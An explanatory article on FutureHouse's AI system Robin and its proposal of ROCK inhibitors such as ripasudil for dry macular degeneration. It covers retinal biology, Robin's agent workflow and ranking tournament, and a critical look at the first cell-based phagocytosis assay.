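# Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration: the drug-repurposing finding made with FutureHouse's Robin

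## Dry age-related macular degeneration and the cells that clear the retina's waste

Ripasudil is an eye drop that doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems for scientific research, proposed it as a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), in which cells in the central retina are slowly lost without blood vessels leaking. The laboratory's system Robin had suggested the drug, and Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Robin* that it made cultured human retinal support cells take up more fluorescent beads. A peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026. In its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), the researchers still claim efficacy only in vitro, meaning in cells outside the body.

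### The macula and how it fails

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensing cells, called photoreceptors, are rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which detect colour and fine detail. People use the macula, a small area at the centre of the retina, to read, drive and recognise faces. Each photoreceptor ends in an outer segment, a stack of membrane disks packed with the light-sensitive protein opsin.

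The tips of the outer segments touch the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a single layer of dark cells. A thin sheet called Bruch's membrane separates the RPE from the choroid, a bed of blood vessels. Everything the photoreceptors draw from those vessels has to cross the RPE. *The cell biology of the retinal pigment epithelium* (Lakkaraju, Umapathy and colleagues, 2020) lists its other jobs: it absorbs stray light, seals the retina off from the bloodstream, recycles the form of vitamin A that opsin needs to catch light, and removes worn-out outer segment tips. Mature RPE cells do not divide. In the central human retina, each one supports about 33 photoreceptors, which lose that support when the cell dies.

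The early signs of AMD are drusen, deposits of fat and protein beneath the RPE, and patches where the RPE's pigment looks abnormal. Many people notice nothing at this stage. Drusen lie between the RPE and its blood supply and show traces of inflammation. Lipofuscin, a residue of incompletely digested fats and proteins, also builds up inside the RPE cells. Inana, Murat and colleagues (2018), in *RPE phagocytic function declines in age-related macular degeneration*, cite measurements in which lipofuscin fills about 1% of the cell in the first decade of life and as much as 19% in people in their eighties.

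In some patients, the RPE then starts to die in patches. The photoreceptors above each patch and the fine capillaries beneath it die too. This late stage of dry AMD is called geographic atrophy, and patients lose central vision where it covers the macula. Nobody has established why only some eyes with drusen reach this stage, but researchers suspect a mixture of inherited risk, oxidative stress (damage from reactive oxygen compounds) and immune activity.

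In wet AMD, the other late form, new blood vessels grow out of the choroid beneath the retina and leak blood and fluid, which can destroy central vision. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist and one of Robin's developers, told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that wet and dry AMD share early changes in the RPE but have their own genetic risk factors and diverge as they advance. The wet form affects about 10% of patients but accounts for about 90% of severe vision loss from AMD, according to the review *Age-Related Macular or Retinal Degeneration?*. Doctors can treat it with injections that block VEGF, which signals the new vessels to grow. Dry AMD has no equivalent treatment, although US regulators have approved drugs since 2023 that slow geographic atrophy.

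*Prevalence of Age-Related Macular Degeneration in the US in 2019* (Rein, Wittenborn and colleagues, 2022) provides the best recent US count, estimating that 18.34 million Americans aged 40 and over had early AMD and 1.49 million had late AMD. The CDC, the US public health agency, uses these as its main figures and puts the total at 19.8 million, or 12.6% of the age group. "Early" here means what eye doctors now class as intermediate disease, with drusen at least 125 micrometres across or visible RPE abnormalities, so the count excludes people with only small drusen. The late AMD figure is uncertain, with a range of 0.97 to 2.15 million. The national survey's retinal photographs date from 2005 to 2008, and using statistical methods to fill in missing data raised the estimate by 40%. The rise with age is much more certain, with late AMD affecting about 0.02% of people in their early forties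 and 11% of those aged 85 and over.

Ghareeb and colleagues write in the preprint that 1.5 million Americans have vision-threatening dry AMD. This looks like a mistake, because the similar figure from Rein and colleagues includes both geographic atrophy and wet AMD. The number with vision-threatening dry AMD alone should be lower.

In *Global burden of vision impairment due to age-related macular degeneration, 1990–2021*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) estimated that AMD of either form impaired the sight of 8.06 million people worldwide in 2021, up from 3.64 million in 1990. They project 21.34 million for 2050. Population growth and ageing drive the increase, while the risk at any given age has fallen slightly.

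### How an RPE cell disposes of outer segments

Robin's proposal concerns one of the RPE's jobs, removing the tips of photoreceptor outer segments. A photoreceptor is a nerve cell that has to last a lifetime, so it renews its parts instead of dividing. It adds new disks at the base of the outer segment, and older disks move outward. The RPE engulfs and digests the oldest disks at the tip, a process called phagocytosis. In 1962 Dowling and Gibbons photographed layered bodies inside rat RPE cells that looked like pieces of outer segment, but they could not rule out that the RPE had made them itself. Young and Bok settled the question in 1969 by radioactively labeling disks and following the label into the RPE.

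In mice and rats, each packet is about a tenth of the outer segment. The process follows a daily rhythm, which for rods peaks just after the lights come on. In most species the rhythm persists in constant darkness, which suggests an internal clock.

The RPE seems to take part in cutting off the tips of photoreceptors, though textbooks usually say that photoreceptors shed their tips and the RPE then collects them. Lakkaraju and colleagues consider the word "shedding" misleading. They know of no convincing image of a loose packet of disks that the RPE has yet to take up, and when researchers detached the retina from the RPE in frog eyes, the tips in the detached region stayed on.

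Engulfment begins when phosphatidylserine, a lipid that cells normally keep on the inner face of their membranes, appears on the outer face at the tip of the outer segment, especially around first light. Dying cells elsewhere in the body display the same lipid, and scavenger cells recognise it. In the retina, a secreted protein called MFG-E8 links the outer segment to the RPE by attaching to both phosphatidylserine and integrin αvβ5, a receptor on the side of the RPE that faces the photoreceptors. Mice that lack the β5 part of the receptor still engulf some outer-segment material, but they take in less and lose the daily rhythm.

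Once the tip is bound, the cell needs a different receptor, MerTK, to swallow it. The bound integrin activates an enzyme, focal adhesion kinase, which relays the signal to MerTK. MerTK also needs its own bridging protein, either Gas6 or Protein S. Mice that lack both proteins develop moderate to severe retinal degeneration, but those that lack only one see normally. The classic demonstration of MerTK's role is the RCS rat, which has a broken MerTK gene. Its RPE binds outer segments but fails to swallow them, and the outer segments are completely gone by three months of age.

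When MerTK is active, the RPE membrane rises around the tip to form a cup. Filaments of actin, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton, push the rim outward. Myosin-2, a motor protein that pulls on actin, then helps close the cup.

Much of this machinery is specific to outer segments. RPE cells from the RCS rat still take up latex beads, and antibodies that block αvβ5 stop outer segments from binding but have no effect on beads. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore urge caution about any study that feeds beads to RPE cells. This caution applies to Robin's drug candidates, which went through a bead test.

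The swallowed packet sits in a membrane bubble called the phagosome. Motor proteins carry the phagosome back and forth along the cell's internal tracks, with a net drift toward Bruch's membrane. As it moves, it merges with compartments that hold digestive enzymes, and a pump in its membrane makes its interior acidic. Digestion requires this acid. When researchers injected a drug that blocks the pump into animals' eyes, phagosomes filled up with the enzyme cathepsin D, but the opsin inside them stayed undigested.

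What remains is largely fat. The RPE burns some of the fatty acids for energy, but it also has to get rid of cholesterol and phospholipids. One protein that does this, ABCA1, pumps both out of the cell and onto carrier proteins such as apolipoprotein E. Cholesterol accumulates in drusen, so weak export could plausibly contribute to the disease.

### Evidence that engulfment declines in AMD

Researchers had suspected for decades that phagocytosis weakens in AMD, but they had not measured it in patients' cells. Inana and colleagues measured it in RPE cells from donor eyes supplied by eye banks. They grew the cells in culture, gave them fluorescently labelled human outer segments for 8 to 12 hours, washed off the segments that remained outside the cells, and counted the fluorescent particles inside under a microscope.

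Among six donors without eye disease, aged 31 to 79, uptake fell moderately with age. The main comparison was between four donors with AMD, aged 65, 84, 86 and 88, and three without, aged 61, 71 and 79. Cells from the donors with AMD took up about half as much as cells from those without. The AMD group was about ten years older on average, but the team estimated from the age trend that this would explain a drop of only 13%.

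Seven people is a small sample. The paper reports a P value below 0.0001 with n = 16, which must count repeated measurements because there were only seven donors. The P value is therefore evidence that the cells in these cultures differed, but much weaker evidence that the next AMD patient's cells would differ from a healthy person's. The halving is still large, and it held when the team compared individual donors of similar age.

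Fluid from cultures of human umbilical cord tissue cells restored uptake in the AMD cells, as did several individual proteins from that fluid, including MFG-E8. The fluid also increased the activity of a range of genes in RPE cells, including the gene for ABCA1.

Inana and colleagues argue both for and against the decline being a cause of AMD. It could easily be a consequence, because lipofuscin contains a compound, A2E, that inhibits phagocytosis, and the RPE in AMD also accumulates iron, which does the same. But their 65-year-old donor already showed a loss of about 50%, more than age would explain, which they read as a hint that the failure comes early. They favour a vicious circle in which poor phagocytosis produces lipofuscin, which then impairs phagocytosis further. However, one donor is weak evidence about timing, and cells taken after death cannot show whether the decline or the disease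 came first.

The causal argument rests mainly on animal models, which are less helpful than they seem. In the RCS rat, the retina dies because the RPE cannot engulf outer segments. But people with MERTK mutations develop retinitis pigmentosa and related inherited dystrophies, not AMD. Mice lacking β5 come closer, and Inana and colleagues describe their condition as resembling dry AMD. Lakkaraju and colleagues are more cautious, noting that these mice accumulate lipofuscin and lose vision from six months of age, but their retinas do not degenerate.

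Some of the models that look most like geographic atrophy have a fault after engulfment, when the RPE moves and digests the outer segments. In mice with inactive cathepsin D, the RPE engulfs outer segments but cannot digest them, and the mice go on to lose photoreceptors and RPE cells and to form deposits under the RPE. Mice with a faulty motor protein, whose phagosomes move poorly and break down slowly, develop AMD-like changes as they age. Normal ageing shows some of the same pattern. *Microglia preserve visual function in the aging retina* reports undigested outer segments inside the RPE of old mice, so the cells had already engulfed them.

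A treatment that speeds up uptake could help if slow uptake is what limits waste clearance in a patient's eye, as the donor-cell results suggest, but it could add to the backlog if slow digestion is the limit. So far, there is fairly good evidence that phagocytosis declines in AMD, but the decline has not been shown to cause the disease.

### ROCK and the actin skeleton

The arrangement of actin filaments in an RPE cell affects how well the cell engulfs material. In a healthy cell, much of the actin forms a belt around the cell's edge, with finer filaments in the projections that reach up between the outer segments. In a poorly developed or stressed cell, the actin forms stress fibres, thick bundles that run across the cell and keep it under tension.

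Rho-associated kinase (ROCK) is an enzyme that promotes the formation of stress fibres. When a small switch protein, RhoA, turns it on, ROCK attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, which mainly makes myosin-2 pull harder on the actin and stabilises existing filaments. A phagocytic cup instead needs actin that can come apart, branch and push outward. Another switch protein, RAC1, drives that branching, and RPE cells cannot swallow outer segments when RAC1 is blocked. The case for a ROCK inhibitor is that it lowers the tension and leaves more of the cytoskeleton free to form cups.

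Direct evidence for this comes from a 2018 experiment by Müller and co-workers, described by Lakkaraju and colleagues, on cells grown from adult human RPE stem cells. Cells with stress fibres had a lower capacity for phagocytosis than cells with the actin belt. A ROCK inhibitor shifted actin into the belt and raised the capacity, and a ROCK activator brought back the stress fibres and lowered it.

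Closing the cup requires myosin-2, which ROCK helps activate, so a strong enough block of ROCK might help cups to form but hinder them from closing. The net effect was positive in Müller's cells, but the balance could change with the dose. A drug that dissolves stress fibres is most useful in cells that are full of them, as cultured RPE cells often are, particularly the widely used cell lines. An RPE cell in a living eye may benefit less if its actin is already where it should be. The culture experiments cannot show how closely the RPE of an AMD patient resembles the poorly organised cells in a dish.

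The gene data from Inana and colleagues suggest that activating the Rho family of switch proteins promotes phagocytosis. That family includes both RhoA and RAC1, and one of the genes whose expression rose in their cells, PAK3, makes an enzyme that responds to RAC1. The data may therefore be compatible with the idea that inhibiting ROCK promotes phagocytosis, since more RAC1 activity and less ROCK activity could both have that effect.

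### Drug repurposing and Robin

Ripasudil was already a medicine, so this is a case of drug repurposing, which means finding a new disease to treat with a drug developed for another purpose. Repurposing is attractive because much of the early work, such as making the compound and checking its basic safety in people, is already done. Researchers still need new trials to prove that the drug works in the new disease.

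Ghareeb and colleagues argue that repurposing tends to lag behind the knowledge that would justify it. Their main example is dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme BRAF. Its molecular action was clear by 2010. Its ability to protect hearing follows from blocking BRAF, but emerged only about ten years later, from a screen of many compounds that had no prior theory behind it. They count a lag of 22 years for ketamine and 13 for KarXT. If the relevant findings were already published, a system that reads widely enough might connect them sooner. But these examples are all successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show how many equally reasonable connections in the literature would fail in the laboratory, and the usefulness of such a system depends on that number.

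The description of what Robin had identified became more careful between the two versions, changing from "a novel treatment" for dry AMD in the 2025 abstract to "promising therapeutic candidates" in the 2026 abstract, as Marginal Revolution quotes it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's press notice, adds that the candidates would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

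Robin is a program that coordinates three AI agents, each a language model with tools for one kind of task. Crow searches the scientific literature and writes short answers, Falcon compiles long reports on single subjects, such as a drug, and Finch writes and runs code to analyse experimental data. A user gives Robin the name of a disease, and it proposes a mechanism to target, a laboratory test and a list of drugs. Human scientists then run the experiments and return the data for Finch to analyse. According to Nature Asia, the system used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both from the first half of 2025. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that a small team took two and a half months to get from the idea of Robin to a submitted paper.

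## How Robin chose a mechanism and a first list of drugs

Tran reports that FutureHouse's researchers picked dry AMD as a case study and gave Robin the name of the disease. In their instructions for running the code, Ghareeb and colleagues list only a few other settings, such as how many cell tests and drugs to propose and which language model to use. Robin first chose a disease mechanism and a laboratory test for it, then looked for drugs to try in that test.

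OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and proposals in both stages, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the proposals. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so Robin's results are a poor guide to what the same workflow could do today.

### From a disease to a cell test

o4-mini began by writing search questions about the biology of dry AMD and about ways to imitate it in cultured cells. In the prompt, the developers told it that a 20-person scientific team would research the questions in depth, but in fact they went to Crow. Crow uses PaperQA2, an earlier FutureHouse system for searching and summarising papers. It can also draw on clinical trial reports and on Open Targets, a public database that links genes and drugs to diseases. According to the preprint, Robin reviewed 151 papers at this point.

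Using Crow's answers, o4-mini proposed ten mechanisms that might cause dry AMD. Each came with an assay, a laboratory test that shows whether a drug affects the mechanism. Crow then searched the literature again and wrote an evaluation of each proposal, covering what the assay measures, how central the mechanism is to the disease, whether anyone had used the assay to find drugs before, and its strengths and weaknesses. Claude read these evaluations two at a time and chose the better assay from each pair. Ten proposals make only 45 pairs, so Claude judged them all.

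The winning proposal was to treat dry AMD by increasing phagocytosis in RPE cells. Robin suggested feeding fluorescently labelled outer segments to either patients' RPE cells or ARPE-19, a human RPE cell line that many laboratories keep. It proposed measuring the uptake by flow cytometry, in which an instrument passes cells through a laser beam one at a time and records how brightly each one glows.

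This contest ranked assays, and an assay can be good without testing an important cause of disease. The developers asked for biological relevance, simplicity and a fast readout, and they told the judge to prefer tests that a standard laboratory could run easily. Phagocytosis suits a fast, simple test because cells engulf particles within hours. A mechanism that takes decades to unfold, or that involves the choroid and the immune system as well as the RPE, is much harder to reproduce in a dish, so it would probably have lost even if it mattered more to patients. Robin's choice therefore adds little to the evidence that weak phagocytosis causes dry AMD.

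The evaluations were also somewhat one-sided, because the developers had asked Crow for "a compelling argument" that each mechanism is central to the disease. Crow had to include weaknesses, and the developers told the judge to disregard persuasive writing, but the judge could compare the ten evaluations only on the evidence that Crow presented.

### Thirty drugs

o4-mini turned the winning assay into a short research goal and wrote a new set of questions, half of them about existing treatments and half about the biology. Crow reviewed about 400 more papers to answer them, and o4-mini used the answers to propose 30 drugs.

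The developers wanted single compounds that nobody had yet tried for the disease, that acted through a well-understood mechanism, and that a laboratory could buy, if possible with a catalogue number. Chemical suppliers sell many compounds that are not medicines, so the article *Put the Lab in the Loop* is wrong to assume that commercially available drugs must have passed safety tests. Robin later proposed one of these compounds, KL001, which nobody has ever used in humans, according to Rodriques and colleagues.

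Falcon then wrote a long report on each drug, covering its origin, its previous uses in medicine or research, how it acts on the cell, and its expected effect in the phagocytosis assay. Claude compared these reports in a second tournament, using more detailed criteria than in the first. The developers told it to give the most weight to the strength of the evidence. Positive results in animals or patients counted heavily in a drug's favour, and known failures counted heavily against it. Safety was also a high priority, and Claude had to consider whether the mechanism was clear and whether the drug could reach the right tissue. Novelty came last, and Claude was to reward it only if the science was plausible and the drug looked reasonably safe.

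o4-mini had to find drugs that were new to dry AMD, and Claude then favoured those with the most published support. This is sensible if a laboratory can test only a few drugs, but it also means that a drug can rise in the ranking just because researchers have studied it a lot.

The judge had to weigh both success in the experiment and eventual use as a treatment, which can favor different drugs. A protein, for example, might work very well on cells in a dish but make a poor medicine because it is hard to deliver to the RPE in a living eye. A single ranking doesn't show which goal put a drug near the top.

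The preprint gives the top five candidates as follows:

- exendin-4, a peptide that doctors prescribe for type 2 diabetes
- fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug
- MFG-E8, the protein that links outer segments to the RPE
- Y-27632, a ROCK inhibitor that laboratories use in cell culture
- AICAR and TUDCA, two compounds given together

MFG-E8 was not a new idea, since Inana and colleagues had already used it to restore uptake in cells from donors with AMD. The AICAR and TUDCA pair is odd because the developers' published prompt rules out combinations. They may have changed the prompt after this run, or the model may not have followed it.

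Robin's lists for other diseases give a better idea of how well the model followed its instructions. Ghareeb and colleagues ran the workflow on ten more diseases and published ten drugs for each. The glaucoma list includes ripasudil and netarsudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. The list for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a liver disease, starts with resmetirom, which US regulators approved for that disease in 2024. The second drug on the list for Friedreich's ataxia, a nerve disorder, is omaveloxolone, which US regulators approved for that disease in 2023. That list and the one for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, each include both elamipretide and SS-31, which are two names for the same drug.

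These entries show that Robin can find drugs that work, but it could have found them in the literature it searched. It also doesn't reliably detect when a drug is already in use for the disease, so a person has to check its lists. ROCK inhibitors appear on three of the ten lists, for glaucoma, pulmonary fibrosis and the nerve disease Charcot-Marie-Tooth, so Robin seems to suggest this class rather readily.

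### Turning comparisons into a ranking

Comparing two reports is easier than putting 30 in order, but it produces a pile of wins and losses that still has to become a ranking. Robin uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model for this. The model assigns each drug a positive number, its strength. If drug *i* has strength $p_i$ and drug *j* has strength $p_j$, the probability that the judge prefers *i* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

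Two drugs of equal strength each win half the time, and a drug three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every strength doesn't change the predictions. The program finds the strengths that make the judge's choices most likely. With these strengths, the formula predicts exactly as many wins for each drug as it actually had.

Suppose the judge prefers drug A to drug B in three of four comparisons, and B to drug C in two of three. The model then rates A three times as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, so if C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 6. These strengths give A a 6/(6 + 2) = 3/4 chance of beating B, and B a 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 chance of beating C, which matches the results. Although the judge never compared A with C, the model predicts that A would win with probability 6/(6 + 1) = 6/7, or about 86%.

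Robin needs such predictions because it skips some pairs. It compares every pair when there are 25 proposals or fewer, which takes at most 300 comparisons. Thirty drugs make 30 × 29/2 = 435 pairs, so Robin picked 300 of them at random to save time and computing power. If it picked no pair twice, each drug was compared with about 20 of the other 29 on average, and 135 pairs were left out. Some drugs will have been compared with stronger drugs than others were. The model allows for this by giving more credit for wins against stronger drugs. For the ten assays, Robin compared every pair, so the model would give the same order as counting wins.

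The strengths measure only what the judge prefers. If one drug has twice the strength of another, the judge should pick its report over the other's two times out of three, but the drug isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

### Whether the judge chooses well

Ghareeb and colleagues wanted the judge to choose as drug developers would, so they asked experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals. They gave the experts' choices to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used them to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the drugs in Claude's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. With 30 drugs, picking ten at random would match 3.3 on average, and seven or more only about once in 200 tries, so Claude's ranking clearly reflected some of what the experts valued.

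How much is harder to tell, because the preprint doesn't mention a separate set of expert choices for this check. If the researchers used the same choices to write the instructions and to test them, the score partly reflects how well Gemini summarised its material. The check also covered only drugs. Claude followed different instructions in the contest that selected phagocytosis, and Ghareeb and colleagues report no comparison with experts for that contest.

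They also tested consistency by presenting identical pairs again. Claude made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the experts were not far above chance. Claude's consistency helps to produce a stable ranking, but it isn't evidence of good judgement, because a judge that always picked the longer report would score 100%.

The experts' score is a problem for the whole validation, because Claude was judged against their preferences. If experts often reverse their own choices, their top ten is uncertain. Combining many comparisons removes some of this noise but can't correct a bias that the experts share.

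The preprint has no data on the more important question of whether highly ranked drugs do better in the laboratory. The team tested drugs from the top of the list, so nobody knows whether the drug in 25th place would have done as well. A reader's comment on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests testing two or three low-ranked drugs alongside the top ones and comparing the hit rates over several screens. This would cost little and would show whether the tournament is worth running.

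### What people decided

Rodriques and colleagues described the intellectual framework behind the discovery as "entirely AI-driven". *Put the Lab in the Loop* similarly limits the human part to naming the disease and running the experiments. In practice, people also made several choices that affected the result:

- They wrote the prompts, which favoured quick, simple assays and drugs with published support.
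- Experts supplied the preferences behind the instructions for judging drugs.
- The team decided which drugs to test, and how many. The preprint says they tested the top five in the first round, but Rodriques and colleagues say ten. The preprint's own table of doses fits ten better. It lists 20 treatments, counting AICAR and TUDCA as one, and the team tested ten in the second round.
- They used fluorescent beads instead of the outer segments that Robin had suggested, because beads were available. They also chose ARPE-19 cells over patients' cells, both of which Robin had offered as options.
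- They worked out the detailed protocol, since Robin produces only an outline of an experiment. They took the doses from the literature, and used the highest where they found more than one.

The switch to beads is probably the most important of these, because RPE cells take up beads and outer segments through partly different mechanisms. The dose could matter too, since blocking ROCK too strongly might stop the phagocytic cup from closing.

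In the version of Robin that the team used for the experiments, the language model could choose which tool to call next, but it almost always called the tools in the same order. Ghareeb and colleagues therefore rewrote Robin as a notebook, a document of code that runs the steps in a fixed order. Language models still propose the mechanisms and drugs. The notebook saves every literature review, the result of each comparison and the final strengths, so a user can trace why one drug ranked above another.

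The publicity for the Nature paper claimed less autonomy for Robin than the 2025 announcement did. Nature Asia reports that FutureHouse and Google DeepMind, which published a similar system called Co-Scientist on the same day, both stress that a scientist would always be involved.

### How much time Robin saved

The Nature paper estimates how much time Robin saved, which the preprint does not. *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, from ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, reports that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand. That number of papers matches the preprint's counts of 151 and roughly 400 combined.

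The estimate works out to 59 minutes per paper. That is reasonable for a careful reading, but a specialist choosing an assay and some drugs wouldn't read 551 papers this way. They would already know part of the literature, discard many papers after reading the abstract, and study far fewer closely. They might also miss something useful in the papers they skipped, which is the best argument for having a machine read them all.

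Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) quotes a broader claim from the Nature paper about all the "cognitive labour" in one discovery cycle. The researchers estimate that this work would take people a total of 872 to 937 hours and takes Robin under two. The human total is about 22 or 23 working weeks for one person, and Robin would be at least 436 times as fast.

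The total presumably includes the 540 hours of reading, which would make up about 60% of it. If a specialist read only 100 of the papers in full, the total would drop to between 430 and 500 hours. Robin would still be hundreds of times faster, but the ratio depends heavily on how the researchers assume a person would do the job, because they estimated the human hours rather than timing a team. People also spent time writing prompts, comparing proposals and checking Finch's analysis, although some of that work would not need repeating for the next disease.

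The comparison excludes laboratory time. In the preprint's experiments, ARPE-19 cells had to grow until they covered the bottom of the well and then sit for seven more days before the team could add a drug. However fast Robin reads, a round of testing therefore takes more than a week.

Blekhman makes this point more generally using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a task takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original time. In his example, reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5%. Most of the remaining time goes to work such as winning grants, getting ethics approval, breeding animals and recruiting patients.

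The 5% is only an illustration, and it is probably too low for a study like Robin's first screen. The experiments in that screen took weeks, while the reading and analysis could have taken a person months, so choosing drugs faster would save significant time. It would make much less difference to the time needed to develop a treatment for dry AMD, because the drug would still need animal studies and clinical trials. ITIF, which is broadly enthusiastic about Robin, also says it remains to be seen whether such systems can shorten drug discovery at scale.

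## The first laboratory test and the compound Y-27632

The FutureHouse researchers tested drugs from Robin's first list on RPE cells, and the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 was the hit. It nearly doubled the signal from the particles that the cells had engulfed. The relevance of this result to an eye with dry AMD depends on which particles and cells the team used.

### From a plate of cells to a number

Ghareeb and colleagues grew ARPE-19 cells in 96-well plastic plates, starting with 10,000 cells per well. Once the cells had multiplied to cover the bottom of each well, the team left them for seven more days without changing the liquid, so that they could form a continuous sheet and start to mature.

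On the day of the test, the researchers prepared each drug at twice its final concentration and added it to an equal volume of liquid in the well. Control wells received only the solvent, DMSO, at 0.5%. An hour later, the team added about 10 micrograms of pHrodo beads to each well and put the plates back in the incubator for three hours. The drug stayed in the liquid, so the cells were exposed to it for about four hours.

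The "beads" were particles made from the bacterium *E. coli*. They carry a dye that glows red in acid and very little in the neutral liquid outside a cell. When a cell engulfs a particle, the cell acidifies the compartment around it, and the particle lights up. This is convenient because ordinary fluorescent particles also glow when stuck to the outside of a cell, so researchers have to remove those particles or quench their light before measuring.

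After the three hours, the researchers used an enzyme to loosen the cells from the plastic. They suspended the cells in a solution containing DAPI, a dye that enters dead cells and binds to their DNA, and ran them through a flow cytometer. The instrument drew up the whole contents of each well and recorded at least 4,000 events (objects that crossed the laser beam), some of which are always debris.

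The red signal measures how much a cell has engulfed only indirectly, because it rises with both the number of particles inside the cell and the acidity around them. A drug that made the compartments become acidic sooner could therefore raise the signal without increasing uptake. The test also ends too early to show much about digestion, which may be the step that limits waste clearance in some eyes.

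### Five treatments, or ten

Ghareeb and colleagues describe five treatments in this round, and Rodriques and colleagues describe ten. The preprint's table of doses is more consistent with ten, but some of the compounds it lists may have been controls. One possible control is PF-573228, which blocks focal adhesion kinase, an enzyme that helps RPE cells swallow outer segments, so it would be a strange choice for a drug meant to increase phagocytosis. The number of treatments matters for judging Robin because one hit in five is twice the success rate of one in ten.

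It is also doubtful whether MFG-E8 belongs among the preprint's five treatments. Robin proposed it as a candidate, but a caption in the preprint's supplement calls it the positive control, a treatment that researchers expect to work and include to check that the test can detect an effect. That is a sensible use for it, given the earlier results of Inana and colleagues. It leaves four treatments on the preprint's list whose results could have been a discovery.

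For each drug, the team used the highest dose it found in the literature. None of the studies that the preprint cites for its five treatments, which count AICAR and TUDCA as one, has phagocytosis as its main subject:

| Treatment | Dose | Subject of the study cited for the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Y-27632 | 20 µM | healing of the cornea's surface |
| Exendin-4 | 1 µM | oxidative damage in human RPE cells |
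| Fingolimod | 1 µM | regulatory T cells, a type of immune cell |
| MFG-E8 | 2.5 µg/mL | serum eye drops for damaged corneas |
| AICAR | 1 mM | an immune protein in RPE cells |
| TUDCA | 100 µM | injury to the intestine |

Testing at a single borrowed dose is a reasonable way to start a small screen, but it makes negative results hard to interpret. A drug that did nothing at 1 µM might have worked at 10 µM, or at 0.1 µM if 1 µM was mildly toxic. Positive results are weaker too, because researchers normally want to see an effect grow with the dose before they attribute it to the drug's known mechanism.

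The four-hour exposure probably favoured Y-27632. It acts directly on an enzyme that controls the actin skeleton, and cells can rearrange their actin within an hour. The study cited for exendin-4 attributes the drug's protective effect to NRF2, a protein that switches genes on. Cells need time to make proteins from newly active genes, so four hours may have been too short for exendin-4 to take effect.

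### How Finch analysed the data

The researchers uploaded the cytometer's raw files, a file recording which well had received which drug, and written instructions. Robin passed these to Finch.

Finch works in a notebook that shows the output of each block of code beneath it. One of its two tools lets it write, change and run a block, and the other submits its final answer. The language model writes some code, reads the resulting numbers or plot, and writes more code based on them. A person can read the finished notebook from top to bottom. Common biology packages are already installed, so a failed installation is less likely to spoil an analysis.

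Most of the analysis is gating, which means deciding which of the detected objects to count. Finch first removed debris. The cytometer measures how much light each object scatters forward, which depends mostly on its size, and how much it scatters sideways, which depends mostly on its internal structure. When these two measurements are plotted against each other, whole cells group together and fragments sit near the bottom-left corner. Finch generally used a clustering program to divide the plot into groups and kept the one most likely to be the main cell population.

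Finch then removed doublets, which are pairs of cells stuck together. A doublet takes longer to cross the laser than a single cell, so its pulse of light has a larger area for the same height. If it were left in the data, it would be counted as one cell that had taken in as much as two. Next, Finch discarded the dead cells, which DAPI had marked, and calculated the mean red fluorescence of the remaining cells in each well. The earlier steps matter because a few very bright objects can raise the mean.

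Finally, Finch compared each drug with the DMSO control using Dunnett's test. For drug *i*, the test calculates

$$t_i = \frac{\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_0}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i} + \frac{1}{n_0}}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the average signals in the drug wells and the control wells, $n_i$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of wells, and $s$ measures how much wells with the same treatment differ from one another. A large $t_i$ means that the drug's effect is large compared with this ordinary variation.

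An ordinary test would accept a 5% risk of a false positive for each drug. With five ineffective drugs and independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and with ten drugs about 40%. Dunnett's test requires a larger $t_i$, which keeps the chance of any false positive across the whole set of comparisons at 5%. It also accounts for the comparisons not being independent. They all use the same control wells, so if those wells happened to read low, every drug would look better.

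### How much the prompt prescribed

In describing the system in general, Ghareeb and colleagues say that a scientist uploads the data and prompts Robin with an analysis approach such as "flow cytometry". The prompt that they published for this kind of analysis is much more detailed. It told Finch:

- which software package to use to read the files
- which control well to use for setting the gates, and to check them on two other control wells
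- to remove debris, dead cells and doublets, preferably by drawing polygons on the plots, without making the doublet gate too strict
- to look for differences between the three plates and correct for them using the DMSO wells
- to consider Dunnett's test for the comparison with DMSO
- to draw a bar chart with standard errors, and asterisks for significant results

A trained technician could follow these instructions without knowing what the experiment was for. Finch still had to write working code, place each boundary and determine whether the plates differed, which is useful work that takes a person hours. It also had some freedom over methods, since it usually used clustering instead of the polygon approach that the prompt recommended. But an expert had already designed the analysis, and according to the preprint, Finch relies heavily on prompts from specialists to give reliable results.

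Finch can also reach different answers from the same data and prompt, because the language model's output is partly random and gating involves judgement. Robin can run ten separate analyses and combine the results to reduce this variation. For the first drug test, the preprint shows plots from one run that it describes as representative.

### The result for Y-27632

The text of the preprint reports that Y-27632 enhanced phagocytosis but does not give the size of the effect. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an account of the 2026 Nature paper, reports nearly twice as much phagocytosis with Y-27632 as without it, and says that a human analysis gave the same result. Rodriques and colleagues name no other hit from this round.

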